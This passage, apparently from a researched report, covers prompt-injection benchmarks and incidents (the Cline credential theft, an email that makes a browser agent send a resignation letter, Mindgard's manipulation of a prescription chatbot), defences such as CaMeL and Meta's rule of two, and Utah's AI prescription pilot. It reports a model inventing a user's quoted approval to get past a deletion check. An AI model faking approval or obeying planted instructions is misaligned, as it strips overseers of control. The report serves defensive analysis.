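| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most other models | | | 24–53% |

This looks like real progress, and the tests excluded Anthropic's additional safeguards against prompt injection. But the benchmark replays old attacks, none of them written to target Fable 5.1. Gray Swan therefore also tested the models with an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The newest version of this attacker succeeded in 56.9% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's injection detectors, which inspect material before the model acts on it, cut the success rate to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36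 scenarios.

All successful attacks in the run without detectors hit an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products send some requests to that model when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content is triggered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result is encouraging for Fable 5.1 but less useful to customers, because the filter determines which model answers their requests.

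In a test of agents using a web browser, 2.6% of attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios once Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines the detectors, which check what the agent reads, with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how well auto mode would stop an attacker who can practise against it.

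The same model can thus score 0.1% or 57%, depending on the task and how much the attacker could practise. Anyone comparing products should find out what task and how much practice a vendor's figure is based on.

OpenAI's models show the same difference between typed and planted text that appeared in the 2025 competition. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

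### Attacks outside the laboratory

Competitions can't show how often anyone tries this on real users, but some of the clearest evidence comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that they had found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's later recommendations.

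A more damaging case that month involved Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers used an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. On February 9, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly explained how text in a report's title could make that agent run commands and eventually expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

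Cline confirmed in its security advisory that the credential was stolen. Khan attributes the theft to prompt injection, and the timing supports this explanation. The sorting agent didn't need a publishing credential, and nobody had given it one directly, but it ran commands in an environment from which an attacker could work towards getting one. Anyone who could file a bug report could therefore use the agent as a confused deputy.

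### Whether it can be fixed for good

According to two official assessments from December 2025, the weakness may be permanent. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with the database attacks described earlier. Those peaked around 2010, after most websites adopted databases without protecting them, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software without designing for prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains even with careful design.

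OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly concludes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to look for attacks on its own browser agent. The model found one in which an email planted in a user's inbox told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist that class of attack.

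Neither organization appears to have revised its view since. The better scores of 2026 don't contradict that view, because both expected attacks to become harder but not impossible. But they draw different practical conclusions. OpenAI, which sells the agent, is optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly will keep the risk manageable. David C puts more weight on limiting what the agent can do after an attack succeeds, and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls every tool the model can use.

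### Training models to rank instructions

One remedy is to teach the model which instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) ranks the operator's instructions highest, then the user's, then text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email. The researchers generated examples containing lower-ranking instructions and trained the model to follow those that agreed with higher-ranking ones and to answer as though conflicting ones weren't there. The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including some types absent from its training.

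This kind of training seems to matter a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to injection. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. The researchers conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its general ability.

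But training only makes the model tend to apply the ranking, and doesn't guarantee that it will in a particular case. Meta's SecAlign-70B, trained specifically to ignore injected instructions, was one of the open-weight models in the 2026 competition, and Dziemian and colleagues describe that group as generally less robust.

The ranking is also less clear when an employee tells an assistant to do whatever a client has asked for in an email, because the client's text is then supposed to influence what the assistant does. The model has to work out which of the client's requests the employee would want it to carry out. EchoLeak's email exploited this difficulty by resembling normal office correspondence.

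### Meta's rule of two

A different approach is to assume that some attacks will work and restrict the agent so that they can't do much harm. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta proposes that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted text.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

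If a task needs all three, Meta's rule requires supervision, either by a person who approves the agent's actions or by some other reliable check.

Copilot had all three properties when Aim Security attacked it. To follow the rule, Microsoft could have kept outside email out of any session that used internal files, or let Copilot read both but display its answers as plain text, without images or links that could send data out. Either change would have stopped EchoLeak without requiring the model to recognize the attack. The rule is also easy to apply, because an administrator can check an agent's permissions without understanding how the model works, provided the list includes indirect ways to send data out, such as images.

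The main drawback of barring an assistant from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send messages is that this combination is also the most useful one. Answering a customer's email with information from the customer's file, for example, requires all three. An operator can split the work between sessions, but if the first session passes its summary of the email to the second, the summary may include an attacker's instructions. The second session would then still be reading untrusted text.

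An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads strangers' messages and can change a public calendar might delete calendar entries, even without access to private data. An agent that handles private data and untrusted text but can't send anything out can't leak the data, but it can give its user a false summary. Meta's rule is therefore best understood as a minimum that rules out the worst arrangements and leaves the operator to deal with other risks.

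### CaMeL and the meeting notes

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is designed to make the forbidden combination safer by separating the model that plans from text that might contain an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, only one of which can operate tools.

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to send the budget to the address in the notes from Monday's meeting. An ordinary agent would open the notes, read everything in them and then decide what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes could change its decision. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

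1. A planning model, which sees only the manager's request, writes a short program. It says to open Monday's notes, find the email address in them, open the budget and send it to that address.
2. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the notes and returns one. This model has no tools.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address carries a label saying that it came from the notes.
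4. Before anything is sent, the code compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it, or to an address that the user typed.

If an outside guest at the meeting adds a line to the shared notes telling the assistant to forward the manager's mail to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, however persuasive it is. The program contains no step that forwards mail, and the model that reads the line can't forward it either.

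A cleverer guest might replace the address in the notes without adding any instructions. The unchanged plan would then send the budget to the wrong person. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL needs the labels. The code uses them to detect that the address came from notes a guest could edit and that the address's owner has no access to the budget, so it stops and prompts the manager.

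Security depends on the code and the policy, so neither model has to recognize the attack. The last step is similar in this way to the check on email addresses that was missing at Meta, but here the code also has to keep track of where each piece of data came from, even after a model has processed it.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for a similar system without protection. Some losses are hard to avoid. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the full plan before reading the email.

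Several attacks remain possible. CaMeL controls what the agent does and where data goes, but it doesn't check whether a text is true. If the manager asks for a summary of the notes, the guest's additions can still make the summary misleading, and the manager may act on it. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program visits an outside web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid.

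The policy is another weak point, because someone has to write it and a loose one lets attacks through. A strict policy would stop the manager from sending the budget to a new accountant whose address really is in the notes, because the code can't distinguish that address from a false one. CaMeL then has to ask the manager, and the protection depends on whether the manager reads the question.

### How people answer approval prompts

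Meta's rule and CaMeL both rely on a person's approval in difficult cases. OpenAI also designed its browser agent to ask for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and it tells users to review these requests carefully.

Users approve most of what agents ask to do. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Even a careful person would approve most prompts, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The share of harmful requests that users approve is more important, but the 93% figure doesn't measure it.

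That share is probably high. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a working year, and one of those requests is the result of an attack. Someone who approves everything will be right 9,999 times and will have no warning before the attack that the habit is dangerous. The attack is also unlikely to look strange. The 2026 competition used harmful actions chosen to be related to the agent's task, and a request to mark an email as read wouldn't stand out among dozens of similar ones.

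People also turn off approval prompts altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong. That can be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but intervening is too late once an email has been sent.

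Anthropic responded by having software answer most of the prompts. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. This may well be more secure than relying on an inattentive person, and the browser tests support that. But the classifier is also a model, so it can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to find them.

Approval can fail even when the user is attentive, if the model can answer for the user. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it. No outside attacker was involved, and Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An operator can prevent such fabricated approvals by having ordinary code collect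 approval directly from the user, through a button the model can't press.

Asking for permission less often should help too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can work freely but can't reach other files or unapproved sites, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The remaining prompts can also give the manager more information than "Send budget to this address?" CaMeL's labels would let the software add that the address comes from notes a guest edited that morning, and that the address's owner has never had access to the budget.

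## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether people can safely review a model's decisions less often as it builds a good record. In a pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions for drugs they already take. At first, physicians check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, they will check renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a sample.

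### What the state waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed such a deal with Doctronic in October 2025, according to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months, the division will not treat Doctronic's AI system as practising without a licence when the system authorizes a prescription renewal.

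Utah can't waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The waiver also covers physicians. Every renewal carries a physician's name, and in the agreement the division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic provider whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. This is more lenient than the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched".

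Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the office's current FAQ, companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves.

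### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks that the name matches, then queries Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

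Otherwise, the system asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines and new medical problems. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

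The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid painkiller. The agreement lists 192 drugs the system may renew, including vitamin E, antidepressants and blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, leaving 190.

### Three phases of review

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

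1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone out.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, but still only with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the first phase will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions.

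Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase and allows sampling only in the third.

The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in the second phase, so a physician may find a mistake too late to help the patient. In the third phase, if the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and ten contained a serious error, a 5% sample would include none of the ten in about 60% of months.

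### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it. The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians called 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

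Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would hesitate over about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22. The other 280 patients would have to wait for a physician, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. Still, many of the disagreements may have been close calls. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

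All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they were grading their employer's product. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system had failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not have known it was missing. Reviewers may also defer too readily to a system's recommendation. Researchers have tested for this automation bias by giving physicians wrong advice from a model.

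In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a critique in JAMA Health Forum, objected that the trial had no plan for an independent evaluation. According to the state's slides, one has since begun, but Utah does not appear to have published any findings from it.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive with Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But in its data sheet, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Patience seems wise, because the extra approvals would come from borderline cases, and a good record under the stricter settings would be little evidence of how the system handles those.

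### What a clean record proves

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its analyses, Doctronic rated the system's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But physicians were checking every renewal before it went out, so they may have prevented some harm. A better measure of the system is how often it recommends something seriously wrong.

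Suppose physicians check 250 recommendations and find no serious errors. If the cases are independent and the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^250. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 8%, so finding no serious errors doesn't rule out a 1% rate with much confidence.

By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out only error rates that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. For n cases, the highest rate still allowed is the one at which (1−p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a large n this gives

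p ≈ 3/n.

With 250 cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%, so a first phase without a serious error is compatible with a true rate of about one in 83 renewals. If the second phase also had no serious errors, the bound after 1,250 cases would be 0.24%, which would still allow up to 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be much lower, but one couldn't show that from the record alone.

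The bound also assumes that physicians recognize every serious error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4% even when they find no serious errors in 250 cases.

The same arithmetic supports the state's decision to count each medication group separately. Under the original threshold, the first 250 patients might have included only ten on blood thinners, and ten cases without errors are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. With 250 error-free prescriptions in the group, that upper limit falls to 1.2%, although a rarely used drug within the group could still go almost unchecked.

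Showing that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error would take about 3,000 reviewed renewals without one. At a 10% sampling rate, Doctronic would have to process about 30,000 renewals to get that many. The error rate the system needs to beat is also unclear because, according to the office's memo, there is little national data on how closely clinicians check ordinary renewals.

### Mindgard's test of the public chatbot

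In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tried to manipulate Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios made the results public in March in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

The researchers got the chatbot to reveal some of its hidden instructions, then gave it fake regulatory updates, which it accepted. The chatbot tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines. Mindgard said that it had warned Doctronic in January and that the company's support team twice closed the case without fixing the problem.

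In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle replied that Mindgard had tested a different system. In the pilot, the medications come from the patient's records, outside databases check the dose, and the software can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. Pavelle argued that a researcher might get a chatbot to promise a drug, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription."

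This is a good answer to the most alarming results. If the code works as Pavelle describes, the limits on drugs and doses are authorization checks, and no conversation can get anyone OxyContin. Meta's account recovery tool lacked a working check of this kind. Outsiders can't verify all of this. Mindgard said it couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed, though the state confirms that hard stops block controlled substances.

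The reply is weaker on the decision the pilot gives to the system, which is whether a patient should stay on a permitted drug. That depends largely on what the patient says about side effects and new illnesses, and code can't check most of those answers. Axios reported that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. In the first phase, a physician still has to approve the renewal, but does so using information the system collected. In the second phase, the system's approval goes straight to the pharmacy, so its text does in effect authorize a prescription, though only for a listed drug at its existing dose.

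Few people have much reason to manipulate this decision. Pavelle doubts that there is "a large black market for statins", which lower cholesterol, and a patient who deceives the system mostly endangers themselves and could lie to a human doctor too. Patients who play down dizziness or bleeding to avoid an appointment may be a more common problem. Mindgard's test didn't measure how well the system handles them, and the agreement rates don't either, because the physicians relied on the same interview.

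### The call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

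The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a reasonable argument against immediate suspension, but it doesn't support moving to the second phase. If physician approval before each renewal makes the pilot safe, the state will need different evidence before removing it.

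The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar point in June, arguing that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that the system is safe. It asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses significant problems, and opposes letting it renew prescriptions on its own until that evidence exists. The college represents doctors, whose work the system could take over, but its objection is sound. A physician and a model can agree on a renewal because neither has seen the blood test that would have ruled it out. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review becomes intermittent under such staged designs.

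Even a correct renewal can lead a patient to miss other checks. The JAMA Health Forum critique points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for them. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many refills a patient can get without seeing a clinician, in person or remotely.

Delay harms patients too. The office's memo cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and research linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But those deaths include people who missed medication for reasons faster renewals wouldn't fix. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. The state said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

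Relations between the state and the board have since improved, and the board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. At a June discussion recorded in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member still objected that the focus had begun as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

### Access to health records

Much of the dispute is about how little information about a patient is available to the system. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor's record can also include blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a note that someone stopped the drug. Critics objected that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without that record.

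The memo discusses requiring patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but it only requires Doctronic to recommend one of these by a patient's second visit. A patient who declines can still get the renewal, but Doctronic must record the reason.

The office argues that other ways of renewing prescriptions often work without full records too. Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills based on their own files, and telehealth clinicians renew drugs for people they have never met. A strict requirement for records could also exclude people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot is supposed to help. However, the office concedes in the memo that records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

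The office also claims that requiring records would add little safety because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine lab monitoring. But in its own memo, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The first results also suggest that records would help, since lab results were among the things physicians wanted when they hesitated over a renewal.

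The office did propose strict conditions for the riskiest drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent neurological decline and planned procedures, and pass any worrying answer to a physician. Patients would also need current lab results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. Requiring records only where a missing test could be dangerous seems better than applying the same rule to blood thinners and vitamin E.

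### Legion, Nolla and the newer pilots

Fierce Healthcare found Doctronic still in the first phase after seven months. The original term ended in October 2026, and Utah does not appear to have announced whether it extended the trial. The wider experiment has kept growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

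Legion's system renews psychiatric medication. Doctronic's agreement lists how often its system agrees with physicians as a metric but sets no minimum, whereas Legion's system must agree with them more than 98% of the time in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds, and the more generous figure of 97% would also be too low.

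On October 5, Utah approved Nolla's system, which can write a patient's first prescription for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Its task is broader than that of Doctronic's system because it has to assess the condition and choose a treatment, whereas Doctronic's system starts from a decision a clinician has already made.

The state limits possible harm by restricting Nolla to low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The system must turn away minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, or escalate their cases. A wrong acne cream is usually much less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so it makes sense to let a model choose acne creams before letting it renew blood thinners unchecked.

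According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and stop every case that its rules require it to stop. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and later check at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event suspends the system's independent prescribing and returns every case to a physician.

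The sources differ on how long the first stage lasts. Bruce reports that it covers the first 100 patients, while the FAQ requires a good record across "hundreds of cases". The difference affects how well the first stage can test the rule against missed stops. By the 3/n bound, even a perfect record over 100 relevant cases is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Many of Nolla's first patients will be adults with mild acne whom it never needed to stop, so the first 100 patients will provide fewer than 100 relevant cases.

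## How well physicians catch a model's mistakes

Utah's agreement figures can't show how many mistakes the reviewing physicians missed, because nobody knows which of the approved renewals were wrong. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 by planting the mistakes themselves (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

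All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use ordinary reference materials and, if they wanted, read GPT-4o's advice on each case. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes these errors as clinically significant and subtle, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

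Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so a score isn't the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. The mean score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. For the top diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The mean scores differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjustment uses a statistical model to account for other differences between the groups, such as the doctors' ability or the difficulty of the cases they finished. Such differences can easily arise by chance with only 22 doctors in each group. Here the adjustment implies that the group given flawed advice had an advantage of about 2.4 points for other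 reasons, which hid part of the advice's effect.

The 14-point loss understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. It averages all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss on those cases among participants who did consult it was about 40 points. These estimates are rough because a doctor who spots one error may also start to distrust good advice.

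Experience gives physicians some protection against a model's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

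### Bad advice from a machine or from anyone

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information harms a doctor's reasoning, so the result in Pakistan need not be automation bias. A referral letter that names the wrong disease could mislead a doctor in the same way. The effect would be specific to automation only if doctors trusted the advice more because it came from a machine.

The trial can't show whether the source of the advice affected physicians' scores, because both groups received advice from the model (*Trust or Verify?*, AEA RCT Registry, 2025). A third group could have received the same advice, errors included, but been told it came from a human colleague. If that group had scored as badly as the one that knew the advice came from ChatGPT, the source would have made no difference. If it had scored better, the gap would measure automation bias.

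The doctors who did better had a good answer in front of them for every case, so part of the 14-point difference comes from help that the other group didn't get. The study had no group working without advice, so it is unclear how much worse doctors did with the flawed advice than they would have done alone.

The objection is fair, but the result is no more reassuring for a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's errors, because the doctors missed many of them whatever the reason. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. Telling doctors how often the machine is wrong should help if they trust machines too much, but if any suggestion can mislead them, they may need to form their own view before seeing the model's.

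### Warning lights from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a general guide to how far to trust it, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families.

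The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered scores in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different. The true effect could also be too small to matter much. Because the same physicians saw both kinds of information, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since a doctor can't tell from a single benchmark score which three recommendations are wrong.

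Planted errors are also an easy test for the traffic light. Because a researcher inserted them, the three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. They may be more likely to share errors that a model makes on its own. In the legal experiments, models agreed with each other much more often than with the court. If medical models share mistakes in the same way, a wrong recommendation could get a green light, and a doctor might then trust it more than if there were no light.

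### Working with a model that is usually right

In the trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations available to some or all of the doctors were wrong. Trials that don't alter the model's advice give a better idea of how much it helps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians ordinary resources, either with or without a model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration.

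One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through cases with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then compared their answers, pointed out disagreements and criticized each diagnosis. Of the 70 US clinicians included, some saw the model's analysis first, while others committed to their own answer and decided whether to change it after seeing the model's.

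Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis (the paper's abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The trial therefore found no sign that the doctors added to the model's accuracy, but the model's score came from only 30 answers, too few to prove that they were equally good.

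The 75% comes from the initial answers of the clinicians who later got a second opinion, so some of their improvement could come from looking at the case twice, which might help even without a model. In this study, 8% of the clinicians had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial. Everett and colleagues credit the system's design for the better results, but the clinicians' greater experience with AI may explain some of them.

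The model helped most with the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient but make up only 4 of the 19 points on the scoring scale. After a second opinion, the score on these decisions rose in 36% of cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 8%, by a total of 13. On these cases, following the model clearly helped on average, though we can't tell from the scores whether any of the decreases would have hurt a patient.

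Clinicians who saw the model's analysis before assessing the case themselves scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who went first. Being swayed by advice usually helps when most of it is right. The trial included no deliberately wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching them. A version of the Pakistani trial that also varied the order could test this.

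The order also affected the model's answers. In the second-opinion group, clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the doctor's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

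These results don't show that physicians assisted by a model always do worse than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* argues that a diagnostic model's value may depend on both its quality and how its advice fits into a physician's reasoning during a consultation.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The models in those trials are old, and newer systems have a larger lead over physicians. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of clinicians who decide together what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft published a comparison of MAI-DxO with general physicians in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

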